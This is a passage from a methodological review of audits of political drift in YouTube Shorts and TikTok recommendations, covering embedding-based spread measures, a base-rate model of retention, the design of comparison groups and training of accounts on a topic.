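The original CLIP vectors cannot have produced these numbers. If every vector xᵢ has length one and m is their mean, then

total variance = average of ‖xᵢ − m‖² = 1 − ‖m‖²

The variance of vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1, and two such vectors can't be more than 2 apart. The table has variances up to 89 and distances up to 16.74, so the researchers must have calculated them after rescaling the vectors or projecting them onto the map. They label the scores "normalized" without defining the term.

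The distances in the table more likely come from the map, although this is an inference. In a bell-shaped cloud of points, the average distance between two points is about 1.77 times the standard deviation along one axis in two dimensions, 2.26 times in three, and about 45 times in a thousand. Dividing each distance in the table by the square root of the matching variance gives between 1.68 and 1.77 in all eight cases, which fits two dimensions but not a much higher number.

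This matters because UMAP does not preserve distances. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) compared earlier benchmarks and user studies of such programs and concluded that UMAP is good for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging how far apart clusters are or how tightly packed each one is. Older methods such as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, do better at these two tasks. Misuse is common, and among the 136 papers they reviewed, UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use of the four main methods.

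UMAP's developers are more optimistic, and UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists meaningful distances between clusters as one of the method's goals. The test results that Jeon and colleagues collected are better evidence than a design goal. Even if UMAP met that goal, the audit relies on the spread (density) within each group, which UMAP represents poorly.

UMAP also tends to draw a group with more points as a larger area. The audit has ten times as many recommendations as seeds, so the recommendations would probably have looked more spread out even if they were as similar to one another as the seeds. But UMAP tends to stretch dense groups, which would make the tight South China Sea seeds look looser than they are. The published figures are not enough to work out the net effect.

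The maps may also not share a scale. The researchers plot frames and captions separately for each group of seeds, which makes four maps. If they ran UMAP separately for each map, 79.13 and 46.91 have no common unit, and comparing them means very little. They don't say whether they instead fitted a single map to both groups, which would have avoided this problem.

### Spread is not distance from the seed

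Even perfect measurements of spread would not answer the research question. Suppose a make-up tutorial leads to a football clip, and another football clip leads to a make-up tutorial. Both chains have completely left their subjects, but the recommendations cover the same part of the map as the seeds. The overlap on the general maps is therefore weak evidence that general chains are stable, since seeds from fifteen categories will overlap with almost any recommendations.

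Spread can also rise because a feed stays on its subject. Suppose all the recommendations form one cloud with a variance of 47, about the general group's figure for captions. If a tenth of them instead stayed on naval disputes and formed a cloud with the same variance 20 units away on the map, the overall variance would rise to about 65, more than halfway to the South China Sea group's 79. By this measure, a feed that kept some of its recommendations on the dispute would seem to drift more than one that dropped the subject completely.

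The researchers could have measured drift directly with the vectors they already had. For seed i and the video at depth d in its chain,

driftᵢ(d) = 1 − cos(seedᵢ, videoᵢ,d)

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Drift is zero at depth 0 in both groups, so D(d) is simply the average for political seeds minus the average for general seeds. This needs no map and gives a value for every depth, whereas the pooled figures can't show whether the chains left their subjects gradually or, as Cakmak and colleagues found from titles and transcripts, at the first swipe.

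A direct measure that compares frames with frames would still depend on CLIP. *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains that CLIP's training compares images with texts, so it does not directly constrain how similar two images or two texts come out. Captions are also sensitive to wording. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) gives the example of a photograph that CLIP classifies differently after a meaningless change in wording, so some of the spread among captions may come from Llama's choice of words.

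Videos that look alike can also have different subjects. A person talking to a phone camera about Taiwan's election looks much like a person talking about skincare, and a naval exercise may look like a clip from a war game. Masood and colleagues sorted 2.65 million TikTok videos into 100 clusters by their images and sound. One cluster contained clips from talk shows and newsrooms, and another contained street interviews. Videos in either format could be political or not.

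Their study does include a way to validate such vectors. They reduced each video's vector to 100 numbers with principal component analysis and used those numbers to cluster the videos. Then they showed 22 people two pairs of videos at a time, one pair from a single cluster and the other from two different clusters, and asked which pair was more alike. The participants agreed with the clusters 84.9 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 80.5 to 89.2), compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An auditor could run the same test on seeds and recommendations from Shorts in an afternoon or two.

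The keyframe audit has no such check and no confidence intervals. Like the positions in a chain, its 29,953 keyframes are not independent observations, and frames from the same video look especially alike. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers could draw 500 seeds at random, with replacement, from each group, keep each seed's whole chain, recalculate the spread, and repeat this a thousand times. They would also need to rerun UMAP, since its layout depends partly on chance. One audit and one set of maps cannot show how much of the 26 or 35 per cent gap would remain if the audit and mapping were repeated.

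### Two divergence scores and two descriptions

Cakmak and Agarwal also report two standard measures of how much one collection of points differs from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the seeds were all political and the recommendations were half politics and half entertainment, it would be 0.31. Applying it to points on a map usually means dividing the map into cells and counting the points in each. Smaller cells mean less overlap and a higher score, and the researchers don't report their cell size.

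The Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points is the smallest average distance that the points of one would have to move to turn it into the other. If the second cloud is a copy of the first shifted three units to the right, the distance is 3. UMAP distorts distances, so if the researchers calculated the measure on the UMAP map, the result is distorted too.

The divergence is 0.889 for frames and 0.708 for captions. The Wasserstein distance, after an unexplained rescaling, is 0.602 for frames and 0.552 for captions. It is unclear what these scores compare. In the text, the researchers describe them as the divergence between the South China Sea dataset and the general one, but their table caption also describes a comparison of seeds with recommendations.

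If the scores compare the two datasets, they mostly confirm that videos about a maritime dispute look different from videos about pets and cars, which was already true of the seeds. If they compare seeds with recommendations, testing for special treatment would require a separate score for each group of seeds, but there is only one score for frames and one for captions. Either way, the scores don't measure whether political chains drift more.

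The researchers suggest that sensitive and general content differ more in visual style than in meaning, because the scores for frames are higher. Their table of spread figures doesn't support this, since the gap between the two groups' recommendations is larger for captions (32.2) than for frames (29.4). They also say the frames and captions reinforce one another because the two sets of clusters are independent. But Llama wrote every caption from one of the frames, so any bias in PRISM's selection affects both.

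### The earlier study of thumbnails

Cakmak and Agarwal, in *Unpacking Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts by Analyzing Thumbnails* (January 2025), used a simpler method based on thumbnails, the still images that represent videos in a list. Their first searches on the South China Sea returned only 1,210 Shorts, so they added search phrases from related titles, descriptions and transcripts until they had 2,094 seed videos. They followed each seed for 50 recommendations and could obtain thumbnails for 100,300 of the 104,700 recommended videos. They used GPT-4 Turbo to describe each thumbnail, with the prompt "What's in the image?", and GPT-4o to sort the descriptions into 20 topics.

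News made up nearly 40 per cent of the topics among the seeds (depth 0) and politics about 15 per cent. Among the recommendations, the share of news fell sharply and politics dropped below 1 per cent, the chart's cut-off. When a second model, Llama 3, sorted the same answers, the seeds had a more even mix of history, military, news and politics, so the starting share of news depends on the labelling model. With both models, the recommendations shifted away from news and towards entertainment.

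The thumbnail study also maps topic words with t-SNE, which has much the same strengths and weaknesses as UMAP. The researchers used the map to find clusters of related words, which Jeon and colleagues consider a suitable use. At depth 0 the clusters concern diplomacy, ships and geography, and by depth 5 they concern crafts, gaming, dogs and memes. Because the map plots words, it doesn't show how many videos each cluster represents.

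A thumbnail shows less political content than its video. One sample description mentions fighter jets parked on an aircraft carrier, which could fit either a report on the South China Sea or a war film. Viewers also see few thumbnails in the Shorts feed, where clips play automatically, and the researchers acknowledge that people interact with thumbnails less there. They left human checks of the descriptions for later work. They used no seed videos on general topics, so the study measures how quickly the thumbnails change but doesn't test whether political content affects that.

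### Several measures of one change

Cakmak's dissertation combines the thumbnails and keyframes with the group's measures of topic, emotion, moral framing and the network of links between recommended videos. It covers long videos as well as Shorts, and studies China's conflict with the Uyghurs in addition to the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. Cakmak calls the overall pattern "multimodal algorithmic drift", meaning that recommendations move away from the seed in meaning, emotion, imagery and network structure together.

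The dissertation also includes work on symbols that the group had begun earlier. COSMOS's *Role of Symbolic Communication on Algorithmic Bias* describes a 2024 study that sorted videos about the Taiwan election by whether their thumbnails contained social, cultural or political symbols. The videos with symbols formed more cohesive communities. An audit that labels all these videos "politics" would miss this difference.

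The term is a useful description, because a viewer who swipes from a coast-guard clash to a dance clip gets a new subject, a new mood and a new kind of picture at once. Since these change together, the measures aren't separate confirmations of bias, just as the shift in tone added little to the shift in topic.

The thumbnail study offers some support for the "cumulative" part of Cakmak's account, because entertainment kept increasing after the initial collapse as the chains got longer. General seeds might have shown the same slow rise. The general chains in the text-labelled audit also run to depth 50, so they would be a good place to check.

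## Choosing seeds and a fair comparison group

At least half of the contrast in the keyframe audit came from the seeds, which Cakmak and Agarwal chose before YouTube recommended anything. The same problem affects any audit that compares political with general content. Two groups of seeds on different subjects usually also differ in age, popularity, language and publisher, and each of these could change how soon a feed drifts from the seed's subject.

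### How researchers find seeds

YouTube's official data interface does not support collecting Shorts, so Cakmak and colleagues used the web-scraping service Apify. Its YouTube tool loads the search results for a phrase and saves the Shorts among them. Which videos become seeds therefore depends largely on the search phrases.

The regional experts who helped choose the South China Sea phrases came from De La Salle University in Manila, the National University of Singapore and the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Experts supply precise terms, such as "China maritime claims" and "ASEAN South China Sea talks". Searching for those terms mostly turns up videos by people who talk the same way, such as newsreaders and analysts. It would probably miss a fisherman's clip of a coast guard ship titled "look how close".

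For Taiwan's election, the researchers took their seed phrases from journalism and academic work. Five of the seven examples they publish concern disinformation, Chinese interference, cybersecurity or influence through social media, so the seeds may cover threats to the vote more than the candidates' plans for housing or wages. All seven examples are in English, although most Taiwanese voters follow politics in Mandarin.

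For general content, the researchers searched YouTube for its fifteen category names. These searches don't sample the categories themselves, because uploaders choose a category from a menu and viewers rarely see it. A search for "Comedy" finds videos that match the word and misses most comedy, and "People & Blogs" is an even less suitable search term. The researchers could have checked how well the searches worked, because the YouTube data interface they used for titles and view counts also provides each video's category.

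Cakmak and colleagues argue that the scraper adds no selection bias beyond the choice of keywords, because it loads results much as a user would see them. But YouTube ranks search results differently by subject. It often uses freshness or popularity as extra factors for music and entertainment, and it tries to put authoritative sources first for news, politics, and medical or scientific information. So the same scraper and settings probably returned established news outlets for the South China Sea, and fresh or popular clips for comedy and gaming.

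In the keyframe audit, Cakmak and Agarwal also set the scraper to sort by relevance. The 500 videos that best match a few phrases about one dispute will look alike, which helps explain why the South China Sea seeds formed such a tight cluster.

### What else differs between the groups

Popularity matters because recommenders learn partly from which videos the same people watch. YouTube, for example, compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers to find new videos. A clip with 300 views provides little of this data, so the system may be worse at finding related videos, whatever the clip is about. If political seeds have fewer views than general ones, the political chains could drift sooner for that reason alone.

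The three groups of seed videos also differ in age. Cakmak and colleagues accepted Taiwan seeds only from 9 to 25 January 2024, around the election on 13 January, but set no date limits for the other two groups. They therefore opened every Taiwan seed after the election, when people were presumably uploading fewer new videos about it. A feed that ranks recent videos higher would have had few to recommend on the subject. General seeds from the same seventeen days would have shown whether feeds that start from other videos of that age drift as quickly.

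A change of language can also look like drift. A browser in the United States that opens a political clip in Tagalog will probably get English videos next, because the feed has little information about the viewer besides location. The new videos may be about something else, but a similar jump would follow a Tagalog cooking clip.

The narrower the subject, the more kinds of recommendation count as drift. A feed that moves from a football goal to a tennis rally is still showing sport, but one that moves from the Scarborough Shoal to the war in Ukraine has left the subject of the South China Sea.

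The number of available videos also affects precision. With 281 Taiwan seeds, a share of 50 per cent at some depth has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the 2,124 South China Sea seeds. Sampling error could easily hide a small Taiwan effect.

Finally, about a tenth of the general seeds were political themselves. If political seeds change by P and all other seeds by N, the general group changes by 0.9N + 0.1P. The difference of differences is then

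P − (0.9N + 0.1P) = 0.9 × (P − N)

The contamination therefore makes any real difference look a tenth smaller. Its effect is small compared with that of the base rate, and dropping "News & Politics" and "Nonprofits & Activism" from the search words would fix it.

### Why a rare topic seems to drift further

A topic's base rate is its share of the average feed. A toy model with invented numbers shows how base rates alone can make political content seem to get special treatment.

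Suppose that at each step the feed stays with the seed's topic with probability r. Otherwise it goes back to the average feed and stays there, and a share b of the average feed happens to be on the topic. (This r describes the feed and has nothing to do with the accuracy of labels.) The chance that the seed still has a hold at depth d is r multiplied by itself d times, so

on-topic share at depth d = r^d + (1 − r^d) × b

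In this example, politics and entertainment have the same r of 0.3, so the feed treats them alike. Politics makes up 2 per cent of the average feed and entertainment 75 per cent.

| Depth | Politics still on topic | Entertainment still on topic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 31.4% | 82.5% | 51.1 |
| 2 | 10.8% | 77.3% | 66.4 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 75.7% | 71.0 |
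| 10 | 2.0% | 75.0% | 73.0 |

After one swipe, 31 per cent of the political chains are still on politics, while 83 per cent of the entertainment chains are still on entertainment. The seed stopped influencing the next video in 70 per cent of the chains in each group, but when this happens in an entertainment chain, the next video is usually entertainment anyway. An auditor who saw only the shares still on topic might well conclude, wrongly, that the feed steers people away from politics.

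Subtracting one group's change from the other's doesn't help. In this model the difference of differences works out as

D(d) = −(1 − r^d) × (b for entertainment − b for politics)

As the chain gets longer, r^d shrinks towards zero and D approaches −73 points, the difference between the two base rates. Deep in a chain, D therefore measures how much rarer politics is than entertainment in the average feed, not how the feed responds to political seeds.

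Cakmak and colleagues found that recommended videos shifted from politics to entertainment when the seeds were political, and stayed mostly entertainment when the seeds were general. The model produces the same pattern without any rule about politics.

### Measuring retention

Retention is the part of the seed's topic that survives beyond the base rate. If every seed is on topic, it is

retention = (observed share − b) / (1 − b)

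At depth 1, the correction gives (31.4 − 2) / 98 = 0.30 for the political chains and (82.5 − 75) / 25 = 0.30 for the entertainment chains. Both values equal the r used in the model, which shows that the feed treated the groups alike. At depth d, the correction gives r^d. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two coders beyond chance, has the same form.

If some seeds are off topic, the 1 in the denominator becomes the observed share of on-topic seeds. This also cancels out labelling errors, but only if the error rates are the same in the seeds, the recommendations and the average feed. The model in the earlier example of labelling errors would label 85 per cent of the seeds, 30.1 per cent of videos at depth 1 and 6.6 per cent of the average feed as politics, and (30.1 − 6.6) / (85 − 6.6) is still 0.30.

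Retention is hard to measure for a very common topic because a small error in the base rate changes the estimate a lot. If the true base rate of entertainment is 75 per cent and an auditor uses 78, the estimated retention falls from 0.30 to 0.20. If the auditor uses 72, it rises to 0.38. The same three-point error for politics, 5 per cent instead of 2, only lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.28. Even with the correction, entertainment as a whole is therefore a poor comparison for politics, and another rare topic would be much better.

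An auditor can estimate b by recording the videos that appear in fresh sessions without a seed, on the same days and from the same place as the main audit. The place and dates matter because, for example, politics takes up more of a feed in an election week than in August. The TikTok audit of the 2024 US presidential race included something similar in Georgia, where the researchers ran neutral accounts without the political training, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

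Platforms rarely publish base rates. Meta said that political content made up about 3 per cent of what people saw in their feeds in November 2022 (Giglietto, 2026, *A Pretty Blunt Approach*). The 2 per cent in the toy model is therefore a plausible order of magnitude, though Shorts may differ from Facebook.

For very narrow subjects, b is so close to zero that the observed share nearly equals retention. Cakmak and colleagues found that relevance collapsed at depth 1 for both the South China Sea and Taiwan's election, so retention was nearly zero for both.

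### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Three explanations could account for the faster drift from political seeds.

- **Return to the average feed.** One video tells the feed little about a viewer with no history, so the feed goes back to what it shows everybody.
- **Too few on-topic videos.** The feed tries to continue the subject but runs out of suitable clips.
- **Deliberate demotion.** YouTube gives political videos less reach than their predicted engagement would justify.

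They make different predictions for seeds that the Shorts audits did not use, and for the spread figures in the keyframe audit.

| Explanation | Niche non-political seed, such as typewriter repair | Popular political seed, such as a US presidential debate | Spread of the recommended videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the average feed | Leaves its subject as fast as a political seed | Leaves its subject as fast as any other seed | The same for political and general seeds |
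| Too few on-topic videos | Leaves its subject fast | Stays longer, because many similar clips exist | Wider for political seeds if the feed moves to neighbouring subjects first |
| Deliberate demotion | Stays longer than a political seed with as many videos | Leaves its subject fast | About the same, since other videos replace the political ones |

The niche non-political seed is the better test of demotion. If typewriter repair disappears at depth 1, as the South China Sea did, there is no reason to suspect a rule about politics. The popular political seed mainly tests supply, since YouTube clearly has plenty of clips of American presidential debates.

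Long videos provide a useful comparison. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) found that the recommendation algorithm favours videos similar to the one the user is watching, so retention for long videos must be well above zero. The collapse on Shorts therefore seems to come from the format, in which a single video has so little influence that the feed tends to return to the average.

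The Taiwan chains fit that explanation slightly less well. If every chain returned to the same average feed, all three groups of seeds should end up with the same mix of topics, but the Taiwan chains contained more non-entertainment videos than the South China Sea chains. With only 281 Taiwan seeds, the difference may be noise, or the seeds may still have had a little influence.

A shortage of videos could also contribute. In July 2025 Tubefilter cited a study by the marketing company NeoReach in which news and political creators had the lowest average annual revenue of any category. Low pay discourages people from making political clips, and a niche such as the South China Sea will have fewer still. But a shortage is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the searches returned more than 2,000 Shorts on the South China Sea, and a feed needed only one of them at depth 1 to stay on the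 subject.

#### The spread that did not converge

In the keyframe audit, the captions of recommended videos had a variance of 79 for South China Sea seeds and 47 for general seeds. Neither a return to the average feed nor the replacement of political videos with ordinary ones (demotion) would predict this gap, because in both cases the captions would have a similar spread for the two groups of seeds.

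If the same small share of recommendations stayed on the seed's topic in both groups, the political cloud would widen. The few recommendations that stay on naval disputes would stretch it because they lie far from everything else on the map. General seeds already lie among the ordinary videos, so recommendations that stay close to them add no width. The two groups can therefore differ in spread even under equal treatment.

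The size of the gap is harder to explain this way. With r = 0.3, about 4 per cent of the first ten recommendations would still be on the subject. If the other 96 per cent were spread like the general group's recommendations, that 4 per cent would have to lie about 41 units away on the map to raise the variance from 47 to 79. Two recommended videos in the general group are typically less than 12 units apart. Either the chains passed through many neighbouring subjects, such as warships and Chinese cities, or the two maps had different scales. Different scales seem more likely, given the doubts about how the researchers made the maps.

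#### What the correction cannot detect

If retention is near zero for every subject, as it may be for a viewer with no history on Shorts, demotion can hardly lower it further. Political and non-political seeds would then lose their topics equally fast, even if YouTube had a strict rule against politics. To detect such a rule, the auditor would need a setting in which some subjects persist, such as the one where simulated viewers watched on-topic Shorts for longer.

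The base rate can also hide demotion. A rule that pushed political videos down everywhere would reduce their share of the average feed. The correction takes b as given, so it would treat this reduction as a natural feature of the feed. Meta's 3 per cent is an example, because the company was deliberately showing people less politics when it published that figure. A chain may therefore return to the average feed even though a rule has already removed most of the politics from that feed.

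### What platforms say about political content

Meta has openly demoted political content. It began testing ways to show less of it in Facebook's news feed in February 2021 and applied the policy worldwide in July 2022. According to Giglietto, Meta did this mainly by giving less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking posts it classed as political. The company began to reverse the policy in January 2025.

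Giglietto measured the effect in Italy using more than 2.5 million Facebook posts from 901 accounts between 2021 and 2025. He looked for sudden, lasting changes in the weekly figures of members of parliament who held seats both before and after the 2022 election, then checked whether other groups of accounts changed at the same times. Average views per post for the re-elected members fell by 72 per cent, from about 53,000 to 15,000, and recovered to 65 per cent of the original level after the reversal. The first of these changes came in autumn 2021, about ten months before the announced worldwide date.

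The study covers only political accounts, so it has no comparison group, such as Italian football clubs. A general fall in Facebook reach over those years could account for part of the 72 per cent fall. The rebound soon after Meta announced the reversal is good evidence that the policy caused much of the fall, and it partly makes up for the missing comparison group. Repeating an audit of Shorts with the same seeds every month for several years could reveal similar sudden changes, which a single audit cannot show.

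Meta's policy is now to treat political content "more like other types of content", according to *Our Approach to Political Content* (updated September 2025). Instagram may recommend political Reels from accounts that users don't follow, and users can adjust how much political content they see. An audit of Reels from 2023 therefore reflects a policy that is no longer in effect.

YouTube has published no comparable rule. According to its *Recommendations* page, a channel's reputation and quality help determine how, when and to whom YouTube shows its videos, and YouTube gives more prominence to "high-quality voices" for news, personal finance, and medical and scientific information. During the 2022 US midterm elections, YouTube said that its search results and "watch next" panels were promoting established outlets such as PBS NewsHour and The Wall Street Journal, and that it was keeping "borderline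 content" from spreading widely through recommendations.

The company's statements on the 2026 midterms are similar. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, writes that YouTube bans content that misleads people about how, when or where to vote, and that it enforces the ban regardless of political affiliation. She mentions no limit on recommending political videos. Three days after the vote, YouTube (2026) reported that more than 35 million US viewers had watched election-related content on Election Day, and that it had connected viewers directly to live coverage.

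These statements suggest that YouTube promotes some political sources and restricts others, rather than reducing political content as a whole. That policy could still cause drift from particular seeds. YouTube might favor news networks over a small creator's political clip, and if few networks have a suitable Short on the subject, the next video might be a comedy sketch. The viewing figures are weak evidence about Shorts because much of the election audience was watching livestreams.

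Published policies are also incomplete. Meta publicly announced its reduction of political content, but Giglietto found no mention of it in the company's election reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. YouTube describes no demotion of political content, but this is weak evidence that none exists.

TikTok lets users change the mix of topics in their feeds. Tubefilter's *Want a new For You Page?* (2024) describes sliders that make categories such as "current affairs" and "humor" appear more or less often. Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in your 'For You' feed* reports that TikTok later extended the sliders to all users, and that they "won't eliminate any topics entirely". The base rate of political content on TikTok therefore varies with each user's settings, and an audit using a new account captures only the default rate.

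Governments may also change base rates. Sood (2026) reports in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* that the UK is considering rules to help viewers of YouTube and TikTok find the BBC and other public service broadcasters when major news breaks. YouTube objects that it might have to recommend certain news channels ahead of other creators' videos. If the rules applied to short-video feeds, a British audit during an election would find more news in the average feed than an American one, even if both used the same seeds.

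### The same news in two formats

*Long Story Short* (Jiang, Arya and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) has the most careful seed selection in this field. Many news organisations publish a short and a long version of the same item, and the researchers used these pairs as seeds. From political and non-political seeds, they collected 50,000 pairs of recommendations, each with one from the long format and one from the short format.

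The matching pairs a short video with a long version from the same publisher about the same event, usually released at about the same time. This removes most of the differences that complicate the other Shorts studies. If the short version leads away from politics sooner than the long version, its subject cannot be the reason.

The researchers compare how often the two formats recommend political videos, how varied the recommendations are, how much engagement the recommended videos have, and whether those videos match the seed's partisan leaning. In the abstract they report "fundamental differences" between the two algorithms but give no figures for these measures, so the study's design is more useful here than its result.

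The study can measure retention without recording the average feed separately because it includes non-political seeds. In the toy model, a chain from a political seed contains politics with probability r^d + (1 − r^d) × b. A chain from a non-political seed contains it only after returning to the average feed, with probability (1 − r^d) × b. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves r^d, the retention.

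This shortcut assumes the same retention r for both kinds of seed, but the result barely depends on that assumption when the topic is rare. If r were 0.1 for political seeds and 0.5 for the others, with a base rate of 2 per cent, the subtraction at depth 1 would give 0.108 instead of 0.1. To test for special treatment, the auditor also has to repeat the subtraction in the other direction, for example by comparing how often health news follows health seeds with how often it follows political seeds, and then check whether health has higher retention than politics.

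YouTube gives prominence to sources it considers authoritative, so political clips from a television network may fare better than the same footage from an individual. A network also chooses which stories to turn into Shorts and probably prefers the more dramatic ones. The short version usually has its own title and opening, and its view count may be very different from the long version's. Pairs of long and short versions are a good match for comparing formats, but the political and non-political seeds still need matching with each other.

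### What a fair comparison group must match

The comparison group should be one or more subjects as narrow as the political one. If the political subject is the South China Sea, deep-sea fishing or container shipping would be a much better comparison than "Sports" or "Entertainment". The videos would also look more alike, since both groups would show ships and the sea.

The subjects should have similar base rates and a similar supply of videos. A rough check on supply is to run the same number of search phrases for each subject, then count the Shorts returned and the people who uploaded in the past month. Base rates must be measured directly, from fresh sessions or from the chains of the other group.

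Within each pair of subjects, every political seed needs a partner with a similar number of views, upload date, length, language and type of publisher. Length matters because a fixed watch time covers more of a short clip than of a long one. If there is no exact partner, the researcher can use the closest one and report the remaining differences, as medical researchers do when comparing patients who received different treatments.

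The comparison seeds should also fall under the same search rules as the political seeds. YouTube prioritises authoritative sources on politics, medicine and science, and its recommendations give similar prominence to high-quality sources on personal finance. Seeds about vaccines or mortgages would therefore pass through much the same filters as political ones. If they drift as fast as political seeds, the cause may be YouTube's preference for certain sources, but if they drift more slowly, politics itself is a more likely cause.

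Health and finance are risky comparison subjects because they can easily turn political. Meta's definition of political content covers posts that may relate to "laws, elections or social topics", which could include a clip about vaccine mandates or interest rates. A platform that demotes politics uses its own classifier, and researchers don't know which posts it labels political. It is safer to use several comparison subjects at different distances from politics, such as mortgages, container shipping and typewriter repair.

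An audit needs four groups of seeds to separate the three explanations: a political and a non-political subject with many videos, and a political and a non-political subject with few. If supply matters, feeds will drift faster from the two subjects with few videos. If YouTube demotes politics, feeds will drift faster from each political subject than from the non-political subject with a similar number of videos. If feeds drift equally fast from all four after the correction for base rates, they are probably returning to the average feed whatever the seed.

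The number of seeds in each group depends on the difference the auditor wants to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a retention of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent at the usual significance level, each group needs about 430 seeds. The South China Sea audit had nearly five times as many, so the same effort could have covered four well-matched groups. The scripts should open the groups in random order over the same days, from the same location and with the same rules for watching, so that a breaking news story or a change to the algorithm affects all of them equally.

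## Accounts trained on a topic on TikTok

A fresh session is a poor way to detect a rule against politics if the feed drops every subject after the first swipe. Accounts trained on a topic avoid this problem. Once an account is trained, a script scrolls the For You page, TikTok's main feed, for days and records the recommendations. If the feed keeps supplying one topic but drops another after the same training, the difference needs explaining.

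### How quickly an interest takes hold

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how soon the feed responds to an account's interests. Between June and August 2024 they ran 42 automated accounts that appeared to be in the United States, most for about a week and 3,000 videos. Some accounts had an interest in gaming, some in food and some in both. The accounts never searched for anything. They watched the For You page, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the account's interest. If it did, the account liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise the account left after 5 to 10 per cent of the video.

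The researchers then looked for the point where the share of matching videos jumped. Gaming accounts reached it after 66 videos on average, accounts with both interests after 93, and food accounts after 140. Most accounts reached it within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over the whole run, gaming videos made up 67 per cent of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food videos made up 52 per cent of the food accounts' feeds.

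Baumann and colleagues also found that, in the gaming accounts, the next video was about gaming 68.4 per cent of the time after a gaming video and 67.0 per cent of the time after any other video. For food the figures were 56.0 and 49.7 per cent. As in the toy model, retention from one video to the next is the first figure minus the second, which is only 1.4 percentage points for gaming and 6.3 for food. The next video therefore depended little on the current video and heavily on the account's accumulated history. The fresh sessions on Shorts fit this pattern, since their only history is a single seed.

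Training also moved the feed away from the most popular videos. The more closely a feed matched an account's interest, the fewer likes its videos had and the longer they ran. The general rise in popularity that the Shorts audits recorded may therefore be typical of viewers the platform knows nothing about.

The study has no true base rate, because TikTok removed the accounts without interests during the experiment. Its two substitutes are the share of matching videos before the jump and the share of each topic in the feeds of accounts trained on the other topic. In five of the gaming runs, food made up 2.3 to 3.6 per cent of the videos. This probably understates the share of food in the average feed, since gaming had already displaced most other topics, but it is far below 52 per cent.

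### What it takes to train an account

The accounts in that study gave TikTok every signal they could. Watching alone may be too weak a signal to change a feed. In the pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, accounts passively watched a large random sample of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, and their feeds did not become meaningfully political.

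The researchers then had the accounts search by name for partisan channels, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and watch ten videos from each of five channels a day for three days. They matched the left and right channels by type and, roughly, by number of followers. To check the training, a script requested about 60 recommendations per account without playing them, so that the check would not train the account further. An account passed if more than 35 per cent of these videos were political and more of them matched its leaning than had the opposite leaning. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them after one or two extra days. On average, the left-leaning accounts' feeds were 45 per cent left-leaning and 5 per cent right-leaning, and the right-leaning accounts' feeds were 41 per cent right-leaning and 6 per cent left-leaning.

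Training accounts by watching videos worked in a larger audit. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, had each account watch up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party in a single day. Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, reports that accounts watched each training video for one minute, or almost seven hours for 400 videos. The amount of viewing may explain why this worked when the pilot did not, and using a limited set of channels may also have helped.

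| Audit | How accounts showed their interest | What they did in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | No separate training | Liked, rewatched and followed matching videos; left others early |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Watched up to 400 partisan videos in a day | Watched each recommendation for ten seconds |
| *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* | Searched for five channels and watched 50 videos a day for three days | Loaded about 60 recommendations without playing them |
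| Pecher and colleagues | Searched, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos | Watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos; skipped others after a second or two |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. An account that keeps liking videos on its topic renews its training every day, while one that watches every video for ten seconds gives the feed no further guidance. A topic can therefore fade from the second kind of account's feed just because the training is out of date.

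Checking the training also has a drawback. Researchers who drop accounts whose feeds never turned political cannot discover that feeds are hard to train on politics, which would bias a study of drift. This was not a problem in the comment study, which needed partisan accounts for another purpose.

### Sixty-eight accounts and five topics

Pecher and colleagues applied the same training to four polarising topics and one neutral topic, cooking. The polarising topics were the belief that the Earth is flat, vaccination, climate change and US politics, each with a "support" and an "oppose" stance. Supporters accept that the Earth is flat, favour vaccines or accept that the climate is changing. For US politics, "support" means the right and "oppose" means the left.

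The accounts formed three groups.

- **Both interests.** Thirty-two accounts, four for each combination of topic and stance, trained on 25 cooking videos and then on 25 videos from their polarising topic. After three days in the feed they watched another 25 polarising videos.
- **Polarising topic only.** Another 32 accounts trained on 25 videos from the polarising topic alone.
- **Both political sides.** Four accounts trained on 25 right-wing and 25 left-wing videos about US politics.

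The first two groups ran in September 2025 and the third in January 2026, all through US internet addresses. After training, each account waited a day and then scrolled its For You page for up to about an hour a day, for 15 days in the first two groups and nine in the third.

The accounts acted on labels from GPT-4.1, a language model. It used each video's description, author, on-screen text stickers and speech-recognition transcript to classify the video as the account's topic, cooking or "other", and to label its stance. An account watched in full, liked and bookmarked any video that matched its topic and stance. Accounts in the first two groups did the same with every cooking video, including accounts that had never trained on cooking.

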